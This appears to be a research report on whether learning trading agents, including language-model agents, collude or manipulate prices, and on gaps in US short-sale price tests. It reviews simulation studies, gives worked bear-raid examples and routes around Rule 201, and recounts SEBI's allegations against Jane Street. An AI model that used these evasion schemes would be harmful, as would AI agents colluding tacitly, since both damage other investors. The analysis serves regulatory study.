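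Using different models does not necessarily prevent coordination. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger model anchored prices high and a smaller one followed. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the prices of a pair of GPT-5-mini agents from well above the study's benchmark to below it.

### Agents that competed

Other simulations have found no collusion. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained agents to act as market makers, which earn the spread between their bids and offers. Two profit-seeking agents earned 506 and 437 when each had the market to itself, but only 193 and 275 when they shared it. They quoted different prices, and one took 63% of the trades. An agent trained to reduce its rival's profits narrowed the average spread further.

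But the design made collusion unlikely. The researchers trained one agent first and then trained the others against a fixed copy of it, so no two agents adapted to each other. The asset's price also moved independently of the agents' trades, which ruled out manipulation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The result was less reassuring when two copies of the second agent were paired. Together they earned 442, about the same as one copy earned alone, and the average spread was no narrower. The copies quoted nearly the same prices without having learned to cooperate, and customers gained nothing from having a second market maker.

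Learning agents can also interfere with each other's learning. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) simulated a market in which many agents learned from prices at once. Each agent's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from, and the agents earned less than fully informed rational traders would have. The market also became less liquid and less efficient. If live markets contain many learning agents, this noise could make it harder for them to learn to coordinate, though it hurts other investors too.

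### Whether anything enforces the supposed cartels

High profits don't prove that agents are colluding. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) argue that a cartel exists only if its members would punish any member that cheated. They test for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cheat for one round in the copy, and comparing how its rival behaves in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any difference comes from the cheating.

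They applied the test to a trading market much like the one in Dou and colleagues' first paper and to a game in which two firms set prices.

| Agents | Market | Rival's response to cheating | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Pricing | Cut its price by 1.3 times as much | No |
| Q-learning | Trading, moderate noise | None | Yes |
| Q-learning | Trading, low noise | Weak | Yes |
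| Small language model trained against copies of itself | Trading | None | Yes |
| Small language model trained against a cheating rival | Pricing | Usually matched the cut | No, in four of nine runs |
| GPT-5.5, with no special training | Trading | None detected | No clear effect |
| GPT-5.2, with no special training | Pricing | Matched the cut | No clear effect |

With moderate noise, the Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a full cartel, even though they did not punish an agent that cheated. Agents that considered only the current round, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, restrained their trading even more. Tran and Yu traced this to the over-pruning bias. It disappeared when they let the agents also update their estimates for orders they had not placed.

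This supports Dou and colleagues' account of the learning bias, but the punishment they found at low noise looks weaker in Tran and Yu's test, where an agent still gained by cheating. The test might miss a strategy that punishes only large or repeated cheating.

Whether the threat of punishment or a learning flaw keeps the agents cautious makes little difference to investors on the other side of the trades, but it matters a great deal to a regulator. If the cause is a learning flaw, the restraint should break down once one firm fixes its algorithm, whereas an enforced cartel would punish that firm.

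The small language models mostly learned fixed habits. One pair of trading agents ordered an amount equal to the value stated in their instructions. In one market this happened to earn them as much as a cartel would, but an agent trading alone did the same. In the pricing game, a price war would have stopped a cheating rival and paid for itself, but the language models almost never tried one and never learned to start one unless the researchers forced price wars into their training. Q-learning agents, which try everything, learned to do so in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience.

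The agents' written responses did not reliably predict their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did match price cuts, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about retaliation but never retaliated. When Tran and Yu let one group of trading agents send messages, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, yet no agent responded when another cheated.

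Tran and Yu mostly trained models that were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might learn more. They also did not test agents that plan negative bubbles. Enforcement matters most in these bubbles because each agent has so much to gain from buying back first. Forcing one agent to exit early in that simulated market would show whether the other agents' responses make leaving unprofitable.

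### From simulated markets to live ones

None of these studies identifies learning agents coordinating in a live market. Goldstein says the data needed to look for it do not exist, because researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said high-frequency trading programs already showed cooperative behaviour without human input. But programs can make similar trades because they respond to the same news, as the floor traders of 1937 may have done.

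Goldstein is fairly confident that the simulation results carry over to real markets, because people may behave differently in a laboratory but an algorithm cannot detect that it is in one. This seems right about the algorithm, though a language model might react to a description of its setting. The larger problem is that the simulated market differs from a real one. Dou and colleagues present their first paper as a proof of concept, in which a handful of identical agents trade under stable conditions for as long as they need to learn.

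In slides discussing that paper under the same title, Yang (2025) asked whether real traders would train an algorithm for so long, and whether conditions would stay the same while they did. Yang's own agents took about 500,000 rounds to almost stop exploring. At one round per trading day, that would take nearly 2,000 years. At one round per second, it would take about 21 trading days, but every failed experiment would cost real money.

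Faster methods weaken this objection somewhat. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that agents using neural networks learned to collude on prices faster than Q-learning agents, though only in some runs. Firms can also train agents in their own simulators before letting them trade. Agents that two firms trained separately might fail to coordinate when they met, because they would not have trained against each other. If both firms had bought the same model, each agent would in effect be meeting a copy of itself. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, some copies punished each other's price cuts from the start.

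## A learned short-selling raid under the two price tests

The bear raids described so far made money because other investors sold. An agent may not need other sellers if small trades move the price more per share than large ones. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market like this and trained a single agent to trade in it. The agent's trades follow a pattern simple enough to check against the uptick rule and Rule 201.

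### Why many small sales and a few large purchases can pay

In this market, a trade of size v permanently changes the price by

f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

A purchase has a positive v and raises the price, while a sale has a negative v and lowers it. The constant θ sets the strength of the effect, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how fast the effect grows with the size of the trade. If δ were 1, doubling a trade would double its effect. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a δ of 0.1, so doubling a trade increases its effect by only 7%, and making it six times as large increases the effect by about 20%.

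The agent gets a worse price on larger trades, so a trade of size v costs it κv², where κ is another constant. Random noise also moves the price. The agent must end with no position, so on average it can profit only from its own effect on the price.

Suppose selling 1,000 shares of a $50 stock lowers the price by one cent, but buying 6,000 raises it by only 1.2 cents. A trader shorts 18,000 shares in 18 lots of 1,000. Each lot sells at the price the previous one left, so she receives $49.915 a share on average, and the price ends up at $49.82. She then buys the shares back in three lots of 6,000, at an average of $49.832. She makes 8.3 cents a share, or $1,494, before trading costs, and the price is still about 14 cents lower than when she started.

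In the market of the earlier examples, where every 1,000 shares moved the price by one cent, her purchases would have reversed the whole fall and left her with no profit. The raid depends entirely on Tsaknaki and colleagues' assumption that a trade's lasting impact grows more slowly than its size. They cite a large body of evidence that the impact of individual trades grows this way, but that evidence concerns only immediate impact.

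By contrast, in the simulated market of *Effects of Price Regulations and Dark Pools on Financial Market Stability* (Mizuta, Kosugi and colleagues, 2016), a short burst of large mistaken orders lowered the price by almost the same amount as a long run of small ones with the same total. A trader in that market would gain little by splitting her sales into small lots.

### What the agent learned

The agent had two neural networks. One chose each trade, and the other estimated the resulting reward. Training adjusted the first network to favour trades with high estimated rewards. The agent trained for 500 rounds of 21 steps each. Its only inputs were its position, the price and the step number. At first it bought and sold more or less at random. By the end of training, it was buying at each of the first 20 steps and selling everything at the last.

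The researchers compared it with a more traditional method that started from the known form of the impact formula, estimated θ, κ and δ from simulated orders, and then computed a trading schedule. The table gives the average gain per round in testing.

| Noise per step | Learning agent, 500 practice rounds | Computed schedule, 500 orders | Computed schedule, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |
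| 0.003 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

The agent's gains were statistically significant at the two lower noise levels. At the lowest level, the computed schedule did better if it had ten times as much data. A schedule based on the true values of θ, κ and δ averaged 0.0023 at that level, so the agent earned only about a fifth of the available profit.

At the highest noise level, the agent's gain was indistinguishable from luck, but it may still have learned. The standard deviation of its results was about 2.6 times the noise per step at all three levels, which suggests that it made nearly the same trades at each. If its true average gain was still about 0.0005, detecting it would have taken roughly 30,000 test rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000. A firm that owned such an agent might also struggle to tell where its profits came from.

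The highest noise level may also be too high. Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the volatility of Microsoft's shares over 0.39 of a day, their assumed duration for a large order, but they seem to have added that much noise at each of the 21 steps. Spread over the whole order, it would be about 0.0037 a step, much closer to the level at which the agent succeeded.

A more serious reservation is that the agent's habit of trading steadily in one direction may come as much from how the researchers wrote the reward as from anything it learned about price impact. In the main experiment, the reward credited the agent for buying and charged it for selling, the reverse of what happens to a trader's cash. When the researchers changed the sign, the agent sold first instead. They attribute the direction of its trades to the reward, which at each single step favours a purchase in the first version and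 a sale in the second. For short selling, though, the second version is more realistic, since it credits the agent for selling.

### The raid in numbers

Tsaknaki and colleagues derive a formula for plans that use one trade size for the first n steps and another, in the opposite direction, for the rest. The worked example below is not theirs, but it uses their formula and their settings: T = 21 steps, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. If the agent sells an amount a at each of the first n steps and then buys everything back in equal lots, its expected gain is

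A · a^(1+δ) − B · a²

where

A = (nθ/2) · [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) · (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κ · [n + n²/(T − n)]

The term with A is the profit from moving the price, and the term with B is the cost of trading. When a is very small, the cost is negligible next to the profit, so some size is profitable whenever A is positive. The most profitable size is [(1 + δ)A/(2B)]^(1/(1−δ)). The table gives results for splits near the best one.

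| Number of sales, then purchases | Size of each sale | Size of each purchase | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, then 4 | 0.218 | 0.926 | 0.001040 |
| 18, then 3 | 0.184 | 1.101 | 0.001042 |
| 19, then 2 | 0.134 | 1.272 | 0.000877 |
| 20, then 1 | 0.070 | 1.406 | 0.000509 |

The best plan is to sell about 0.184 units 18 times and buy back about 1.10 units three times. It earns 0.002316 from moving the price and loses 0.001274 of that to trading costs. The trained agent used the 20-and-1 pattern in the bottom row, and its average gain of 0.0005 matches the best expected gain for that pattern. The agent seems to have found a good trade size for its pattern but not the more profitable 18-and-3 pattern.

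The 18 sales lower the price by 0.00152. The three purchases total the same number of shares but reverse only a fifth of that fall. On average, the agent sells at 0.00077 below the starting price and buys at 0.00109 below it. The model slightly overstates the profit because a trade's lasting impact affects only the trades after it. If half of that impact also applied to the trade's own price, the same plan would earn about 0.0007.

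The units of price and quantity are arbitrary, so we cannot convert a fall of 0.00152 into a percentage. We therefore cannot use the example to determine whether a raid like this would reach the 10% fall that triggers Rule 201.

### Waiting for upticks

Under the uptick rule, the agent could not sell short 18 times in a row. Each sale lowers the price, so the next short sale would usually be below the last sale price, and the agent would have to wait for the price to rise.

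With noise of 0.003 a step, random movements are about 35 times as large as the effect of one sale, so the price goes up in nearly half of all steps. The agent could therefore sell at about every second step and complete its 18 sales in about 36 steps. The delay would not reduce the expected gain, because price impact in this model never fades. But the agent would hold its short position for longer, which would raise the standard deviation of the result by about a third, from 0.026 to 0.035.

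If the agent still had to finish within 21 steps, it could make only about nine short sales before buying back. Its best expected gain would then be about 0.0002, less than a fifth of what it could earn without the rule.

Fading impact would have a similar effect. If buyers return and the price recovers between the agent's sales, the agent has to push the price down again each time. Tsaknaki and colleagues leave fading impact to future work, but it may well determine whether the uptick rule stops this kind of raid or just makes it slower and riskier.

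### Before and after a 10% fall

Rule 201 would not affect the agent until the price fell 10%. The agent could also buy back shares at any time, because neither price test restricts purchases.

After the trigger, the agent would have to offer its shares above the best bid and wait for buyers. A buyer who accepts such an offer does not use up any bids, so the sale should lower the price less than a sale to an existing bidder would. If this halved the price impact of each short sale and left trading costs unchanged, the agent's original plan would lose about 0.0003. Smaller trades could still yield an expected profit, but at most about 0.00016, which is 85% less than before.

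This raid is unusually sensitive to such a change because no other traders follow the agent in selling, so its entire profit comes from the difference between the price impact of its sales and that of its purchases. In a raid that starts a panic, other traders' sales would still lower the price even if the raider's own sales had become less effective.

### Raiders who own shares, and raiders who buy first

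Neither price test restricts sales of shares the seller already owns. If the trader in the dollar example had owned 18,000 shares, she could have sold them in 18 lots, bought them back in three and made the same $1,494.

But she would still have the shares, and they would be worth about 14 cents less each, a loss of $2,592. She comes out ahead only if the price later recovers to about $49.92. A short seller avoids this loss because she holds no shares at the end. Since the trader sold without any bad news about the company, the price might well recover in a real market. In the simulated one it would not, so an owner could get around the price tests but would end up worse off from the same raid.

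An agent can also reverse the plan by making 18 small purchases, which push the price up, and then selling everything in three large lots. The expected gain is still 0.00104, because the formula treats buying and selling symmetrically. The agent sells only shares it owns, so no short-sale restriction applies. The trained agent did something close to this in the main experiment. Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Takanobu Mizuta, in which a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps and modifies its most successful strategies, learned to push up a price and then sell to trend-following traders.

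A restriction on short selling makes more sense if manipulators profit mainly by pushing prices down, as they do in Goldstein and Guembel's model. When the profit comes from price impact or from trend followers, pushing the price up can be just as profitable. An agent that finds short selling unprofitable under a price test might learn to buy first instead.

Rule 201 could even restrict other traders instead of the manipulator. If an agent inflates a share's price and then sells so heavily that the price drops 10% below the previous close, the rule restricts short sellers, but the agent can keep selling the shares it owns.

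### Agents with different positions

A group of agents could divide the selling between those who own shares and those who don't. Suppose again that every 1,000 shares traded move the price by one cent, and that followers sell 150,000 shares once a $50 stock falls by $1.

1. One agent owns no shares. It sells 50,000 short, waiting for upticks if it has to, at an average of $49.75. The price falls to $49.50.
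2. Another agent already owns 50,000 shares. It sells them at an average of $49.25, and the price reaches $49.00.
3. The followers sell, and the price drops to $47.50.
4. The two agents buy 50,000 shares each at the same time, at an average of $48.00.

The short seller makes $87,500 and the owner $62,500. The uptick rule can delay only the first step, because the owner is free to take the price to new lows. Rule 201 never applies, because the price falls by only 5%.

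The price is $48.50 after the agents have bought back, so the owner's 50,000 shares have lost $75,000 in value. The owner again profits overall only if the price recovers, in this case to more than $48.75. Unless it expects this, it has no reason of its own to join in, and the short seller cannot pay it for its help if the two cannot communicate.

A single firm could split the gains internally, but because the uptick rule made firms net their positions, everything it sold after the first 50,000 shares would count as short. The division of labour therefore works best between separate firms, which would have to coordinate tacitly. An owner's agent might learn to sell whenever it saw the kind of dip a short seller causes. The example shows that this could be profitable, but it doesn't show that agents would learn to do it.

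### Taking away the bids

Agents can also lower the best bid without selling anything. Suppose Rule 201 is in force and the best bids are for 400 shares at $50.00, 600 at $49.99 and 1,000 at $49.98. A short seller has to ask at least $50.01. But if members of the group placed the two higher bids, they can cancel them, which lowers the best bid to $49.98 and makes a short sale at $49.99 legal. The uptick rule does not have this weakness because it refers to the last trade.

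With fewer bids, each sale also moves the price further. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' formula, doubling both the lasting impact and the cost of every trade would double the expected gain.

Oriol and Veryzhenko (2015) simulated a flash crash in *Market structure or traders' behavior?* and found that cancelled bids and short sales made the fall much worse. They sent a sell order 20 times the normal size into two artificial markets, each with 250 traders. In the first market, all the traders compared the price with an estimate of the share's value. The price fell by 12.3% and stopped falling when the order ended. In the second, 150 of the traders followed price patterns instead. The order itself lowered the price by only 8.1%, but the total fall was 26.5%. When the price started to drop, some of the pattern followers cancelled their bids and replaced them with lower ones, while others sold short.

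These traders were following fixed rules, not trying to manipulate the price, but the combination of missing bids and short sales more than tripled the initial fall. Oriol and Veryzhenko also tried restricting short sales, citing Rule 201 as an example of such a policy. Short-term volatility decreased, but so did trading volume and the number of shares waiting in the order book. A thinner order book could make the next large sale more damaging.

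### Short-sale rules in artificial markets

Artificial markets are useful for testing short-sale rules because the researcher sets the true value of the share and can see whether a rule brings the price closer to it, which the studies of Rule 201 could not do.

*人工市場を用いた値幅制限・空売り規制・アップティックルールの検証と最適な制度の設計* (Mizuta (水田), Izumi (和泉) and colleagues, 2013) compared several trading restrictions in a simulated collapse of a price bubble. Without restrictions, the price fell below the share's value. An uptick rule prevented this, but it also kept the price above that value. The researchers thought that a limit on how far the price could move within a set time was more promising.

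*エージェントシミュレーションを用いた「価格規制」と「ネイキッド・ショート・セリングの禁止」の有効性の検証* (Ooi [大井], 2012), published by the research institute of Japan's financial regulator, uses a similar simulation to study price tests and a ban on naked short selling. In the simulated market, 200 traders estimated the share's value, 200 followed price patterns and 200 traded at random. An uptick-style rule cut short-sale orders to 53.6% of their unrestricted level and lowered volatility from 0.074 to 0.066. Under the rule, prices fell below the share's value less often and rose above it more often.

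Short selling fell far more in Ooi's market than in the SEC's trial of 2005 to 2007, in which the uptick rule lowered short sales' share of trading in New York stocks by about 7%. The measures differ, but much of the gap is probably due to how the traders behaved. Real short sellers raised their prices to comply with the rule and waited for buyers, while many short-sale orders in Ooi's market were lost when the price was falling. Simulated traders that cannot adapt will make a rule look more restrictive than it is.

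Ooi also tested two kinds of shock. When the share's true value suddenly fell, the uptick-style rule prevented an immediate crash, but the price kept falling for a long time. The second shock was a wave of sell orders at 80% of the last price, equal to a fifth of all orders. This is closer to a raid by owners than by short sellers, because Ooi exempted these orders from the rule. The price dropped sharply and stayed low for a long time, with or without the rule. It recovered sooner only when Ooi combined the rule with the ban on naked short selling.

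The most detailed of these simulations tests a temporary ban on short selling, which is much stricter than a price test. *Hush the Rush* (Aminian, 2025) models 99 traders who switch between following trends and betting that the price will return to the share's value, plus one large investor who trades with borrowed money. In one set of runs, a 10% fall in a single period triggered a ban lasting 20 periods. With the ban, the average gap between price and value shrank from 11.9% to 9.3% when the share was underpriced, but grew from 5.1% to 5.8% when it was overpriced.

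Aminian also measured how one group's selling set off another's, using a ban triggered by a 5% fall. Under the ban, the largest sales by trend followers were about 19% smaller. The indebted investor's largest sales were about 20% smaller, even though the ban did not apply to that investor, because prices fell less and put less pressure on its finances. This suggests that a restriction could hurt a raider who avoids it by owning shares, because followers would sell less. In the original invented raid, if the followers sold 120,000 shares instead of 150,000, the raider's profit would drop from $150,000 to $120,000. A price test would probably have a weaker effect than a ban, since followers could still sell short at permitted prices. Aminian notes that some of the model's random shocks could stand for bear raids, but none of the model's traders sets out to conduct one.

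### Traders that switch and agents that learn

The traders in Aminian's model choose between two strategies that the researcher wrote, partly according to which has recently made more money. Dercole and Radi (2014), in *Does the "uptick rule" stabilize the stock market?*, used the same idea to study the uptick rule in its original, stricter form. Their traders forecast the price either from the share's value or from past prices. The proportion using each method depends on its recent profit and on a number, β, that measures how readily traders switch:

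share using method 1 = e^(β × profit 1) / (e^(β × profit 1) + e^(β × profit 2))

If one method has earned one unit more than the other, 73% of traders use it when β is 1, and more than 99% use it when β is 5.

Under the uptick rule, the price fell less far below the share's value, but it also rose further above it, because the rule stopped traders who thought the share overpriced from selling short. The overpricing disappeared when the method of forecasting from past prices was more cautious, because traders using that method did not believe in extreme prices. The rule's stabilising effect faded when β was high and traders switched quickly to whichever method had just done best.

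If learning agents respond to profits faster than people do, a real price test might also steady prices less as these agents take over more of the trading. This is only a guess, because Dercole and Radi's traders can switch quickly between two fixed forecasts but cannot invent a strategy. They could never discover that a series of small sales followed by a few large purchases makes money, or that buying first avoids the rule.

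None of these simulations of short-sale rules included agents that could learn. In 2012, Ooi put learning at the top of a list of features to add. Tsaknaki and colleagues simulate a learning agent but no short-sale rule, and they suggest building constraints against manipulation into the training. It would be a small step to add the uptick rule to their market, reward the agent with the cash it actually makes, and see whether it waits for upticks, switches to buying first or stops trading.

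## Derivatives, trading hours and venues outside the restrictions

An agent can avoid both the uptick rule and Rule 201 by selling shares it already owns or has bought first. It can also bet on a fall without selling shares, by entering a contract whose value depends on the share price. Neither rule applies to such contracts, although the party on the other side may have to sell the share short.

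### Four ways to bet on a fall

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price until a set date. Suppose an agent pays $1.50 a share for the right to sell 100,000 shares at $50. If the price drops to $47, that right is worth at least $3 a share, and the agent has at least doubled its money. If the price stays above $50, the agent loses only the $150,000 it paid, whereas a short seller's losses have no limit.

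A future is an agreement to trade at a fixed price on a later date, and its seller gains if the market price falls before then. US stock futures mostly track indexes, so they suit a raid on the whole market better than one on a single company.

In an equity swap, a dealer pays the client for any fall in a share's price, and the client pays the dealer for any rise, plus a fee. The client has the gains and losses of a short seller but never borrows a share or sends an order to an exchange.

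A perpetual contract is a future with no end date. It has no final settlement to bring its price in line with the share's, so the exchange makes one side pay the other at regular intervals, often every eight hours. When the contract is cheaper than the share, traders who are short pay those who are long. In a simple version, the payment per contract equals the price gap. If agents push the contract down to $49.75 while the share stays at $50, an agent that is short 100,000 contracts pays $25,000 at each interval, so a raid confined to the perpetual quickly becomes expensive. Cryptocurrency exchanges trade perpetuals around the clock, and some outside the United States offer them on US shares.

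### How a dealer's hedge reaches the share market

A dealer who sells puts loses money if the share price falls, and usually hedges by selling the share short. The size of the hedge depends on the option's delta, which is how much the option's value changes when the share price moves by a dollar. If an agent buys puts with a delta of 0.5 on 200,000 shares, the dealer shorts 100,000 shares. In the invented market, where every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by one cent, the hedge lowers the share price from $50 to $49, as it would if the agent had shorted those 100,000 shares itself.

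A put's delta grows as the share price falls. If delta reaches 0.6, the dealer has to short another 20,000 shares, which lowers the price to $48.80. The dealer is selling because the price fell, much like a positive-feedback investor.

If the dealer priced the puts from the current share price, the agent could profit from the dealer's hedging alone. It would buy the puts when the share price was $50.00 and sell them back at a share price of $48.80, gaining about $132,000. The dealer would break even on the shares and lose that amount on the puts. Dealers know this, so they charge more for large orders.

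Rule 201 slows the dealer's hedge after a share has fallen 10%. A dealer who expects trouble hedging will raise the price of the put or decline to sell it, so the restriction affects the agent indirectly. But the rule has no effect on the hedge if the share has fallen less than 10%, if the dealer already owns enough of the shares, or if another client's opposite position leaves nothing to hedge. The dealer may also hedge with futures or other options.

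### India's case against Jane Street

A trader can also move prices in the share market to profit from a larger position in derivatives. India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused the US trading firm Jane Street of this in an interim order of 3 July 2025. Its main example is 17 January 2024, when that week's options on Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, expired. SEBI alleged the following steps:

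1. Between 9:15 and 11:46 a.m., Jane Street bought bank shares and related futures worth a net 43.7 billion rupees, about $526 million. This supported the index, which had opened sharply lower.
2. Meanwhile it sold call options, which gain value when the index rises, and bought puts. Its bet on a fall came to the equivalent of 321 billion rupees of shares, 7.3 times its purchases.
3. From 11:49 a.m. until the close it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell.

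SEBI calculated that Jane Street lost 616 million rupees on shares and futures and made 7.35 billion on options, for a net gain of about $81 million. SEBI alleged manipulation on 21 days in all. It ordered the firm to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, about $567 million, and barred it from the market. The firm deposited the money, and SEBI let it resume trading later that month.

Jane Street called the trades basic index arbitrage. It said the options implied a higher index level than the shares did, so it bought shares and sold the index through options, which should bring the two prices together. SEBI objected that an arbitrageur's two positions would be about the same size. This is a strong objection to the claim that the whole trade was arbitrage, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a firm may do some arbitrage and also bet on a fall. The firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate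 Tribunal in September 2025, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents, including earlier reviews that found no manipulation. The tribunal told SEBI to respond. SEBI's figures come from an interim order, so they are still allegations.

The alleged scheme does not need followers, unlike the bear raids described earlier. Suppose an agent in the invented market buys 100,000 shares, which lifts the price from $50 to $51. At $51 it enters contracts on 700,000 shares that pay it for any fall in the price. It then sells its shares, and the price returns to $50. The agent bought and sold at the same average price of $50.50, so it breaks even on the shares and makes $700,000 on the contracts.

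This works only if the agent's counterparties do not hedge by selling shares, because those sales would lower the price before the agent had built its position. In India, many option buyers were individuals who did not hedge.

US price tests would not have hindered such a scheme, because the agent in the example sells only shares it bought earlier and the price falls by about 2%.

### What Rule 201 covers in late 2026

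| How an agent bets on a fall | Price test |
|---|---|
| Short sale in regular hours, before a 10% fall | None |
| Short sale in regular hours, after the trigger | Must be above the national best bid |
| Short sale at night, after a daytime trigger | The same, but only while someone publishes a national best bid |
| Short sale at night, during a fall of 10% or more that began after the close | None, unless an earlier trigger still applies |
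| Put option or swap | None on the contract, but the dealer's short sales count |
| Index future or perpetual contract | None on the contract |
| Sale of a borrowed token on an exempt venue | Probably none |

### Trading through the night

Under the SEC's 2010 release, the restriction applies when a central processor calculates and publishes a national best bid "on a current and continuing basis". The processors have traditionally done this from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. Some venues also trade later at night. They have their own bids, but the price test requires a national best bid, so it cannot be applied during those hours, even to a share that fell 15% that afternoon.

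*U.S. Markets Prepare for December Shift Toward 24-Hour Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in September that market participants were preparing for a phased move toward overnight trading. If the processors publish a best bid through the night, a restriction already in effect will also apply overnight, without any change to Rule 201.

The trigger leaves a bigger gap, because only trades in regular hours count towards it. Suppose a share closes at $50 and agents sell it short overnight until it reaches $44. They can sell to every waiting bid. The first regular trade the next morning, at $44, triggers the restriction, but by then the agents have finished selling. They can buy back from owners who see the news and sell in a panic. To close this gap, the SEC would have to count overnight trades towards the 10% fall as well as extend the hours of the best bid.

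Fewer people trade at night, so each sale by a raider pushes the price down further. But each purchase it makes to close its position also pushes the price up further, and most of the traders who might follow it in selling are asleep. An overnight raid would therefore probably depend on the price staying low until morning.

### Short sales without a located share

Since January 2005, brokers have generally had to locate shares before a short sale, which means borrowing them, arranging to borrow them, or having reasonable grounds to believe they can be borrowed in time for delivery. On 23 November 2026 the SEC lifted this requirement for short sales between 4:01 p.m. and 9:29 a.m., without advance notice or a comment period. The exemption expires on 23 November 2027.

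The order does not change the price test in Rule 201. It covers only the locate duty in Rule 203(b)(1), and the rest of Regulation SHO still applies, as the law firm Sidley explains in *SEC Issues Order Eliminating Regulation SHO “Locate” Requirement for Short Sales* (2026).

But the locate duty, unlike Rule 201, limited how many shares a trader could sell short. If nobody would lend a small company's shares, nobody could properly short them. Sidley says the order's long-term effects are unknown, but that short selling of small, thinly traded companies could increase significantly. These companies are also natural targets for a raid, because small sales move their prices the most.

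An agent might not have to borrow any shares, because some overnight sessions count trades after 9 p.m. as the next day's. Sidley warns that a trader who sells short before 8 p.m. and buys back after 9 p.m. may fail to deliver on time, because the two trades settle on different days. By the same convention, a short sale at 10 p.m. and a purchase at noon the next day would settle on the same day and cancel out, so the agent would owe no shares and pay no lending fee.

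If the agent fails to deliver, the broker must close out the position and may have to borrow shares before any further short sales in that stock. Firms that settle trades can also keep requiring a locate or limit how much a client may short, and the SEC can still prosecute manipulation. These safeguards mostly work against traders who hold a short position longer than a day, so they would do little to stop a raid that ends by noon.

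### Tokenized shares

On 17 September 2026 the SEC gave some venues for tokenized shares a five-year exemption from registering as exchanges. A tokenized share's ownership record is kept at least partly on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) says the tokens must carry the same rights as ordinary shares, including votes and dividends. WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) describes synthetic tokens that only track a share's price. The exemption excludes these tokens, so it does not legalise a new kind of swap.

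The exemption may leave nobody to enforce Rule 201 on these venues, although it does not amend the rule. Rule 201 binds exchanges, alternative trading systems and firms that execute orders internally, and an exempt venue need not be any of these. Morrison Foerster notes that Regulation NMS requirements for such venues generally do not apply to the exempt trading, while other rules outside the order's scope still do. Rule 201 is part of Regulation SHO, not Regulation NMS, so it is not obvious whether it applies on these venues. The SEC could settle the question with brief guidance.

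The price test would also be awkward to apply on these venues because they have no order book. Traders deal with a pool of tokens and dollars, and a formula sets the price. One common formula keeps the number of tokens times the number of dollars constant. Under this formula, a pool of 10,000 tokens and $500,000 implies a price of $50. If an agent sells 541 tokens into the pool for about $25,700, the pool then holds 10,541 tokens and about $474,340, and the price falls 10% to $45.

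Buying the 541 tokens back costs the same $25,700, so the agent breaks even before fees unless others sell too. Under this formula, the total paid or received depends only on where the pool starts and ends, so making many small sales and then a few large purchases, which was profitable in the simulation by Tsaknaki and colleagues, would earn nothing.

A price fall in the pool would not by itself trigger Rule 201. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, warned in *Requests for Exemptive Relief from the Federal Securities Laws for Tokenized Equities* that important price changes could happen outside the consolidated tape. An arbitrageur might carry some of the fall into the ordinary market by buying cheap tokens and selling the share, but the effect would be slight because the pool is so small.

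Other conditions make these venues unattractive to a raider. According to Morrison Foerster, the venues must limit the number of stocks and the trading in each, may not lend participants money to buy tokens, and must stop trading when the share's main exchange halts it. They admit only approved participants and publish trades soon after execution. An unaffiliated firm cannot offer tokens of a company's shares if the company objects. Legal 500's *A New Era For Trading In Tokenized Stock* (2026) leaves open whether trading will reach an appreciable scale under the current terms.

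The trading limits may be easier to avoid than they look if each venue has its own, because an agent could spread its sales over all of them. In October SIFMA asked in *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026) how the limits apply across venues, several of which had already announced plans to open.

### The proposal to end the trade-through rule

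The trade-through rule, Rule 611, generally stops a venue from executing an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. If one exchange shows a bid of $45.20, another usually cannot execute a sale at $44.95. On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind this rule and Rule 610(e), which requires exchanges to discourage locked and crossed markets. A market is locked when the best bid equals the best offer, and crossed when the best bid is higher.

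*The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (SEC, 2026) proposes amending five rules, none of them in Regulation SHO, so it would not rewrite the price test. But the test depends on the best bid, and the proposal would change how bids behave.

The test would become stricter in a locked market. If the best bid and the best offer are both $45.01, a short seller has to ask more than $45.01 and wait behind everyone offering at that price. The test does not apply in a crossed market, so an agent might deliberately create one by bidding $45.02 on one exchange while another shows an offer at $45.01. A partner could then sell short to lower bids elsewhere, since without Rule 611 nobody would have to fill the higher bid first.

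The SEC expects crossed markets to stay rare and brief, because anyone can buy at the lower offer and sell at the higher bid for a sure profit. This is convincing for heavily traded shares, where the agent's bid for 100 shares would cost it only about a dollar but the opportunity would vanish almost at once. But an official of the exchange operator Cboe warned at an SEC meeting that little-traded shares could stay crossed all day because nobody is paying attention. Exchanges could keep their own rules against crossing, though the SEC expects most to seek changes.

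Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify whether quotes from tokenized venues would count towards the national best bid. If they did, an agent could shift the price test's reference point by trading in a small pool.

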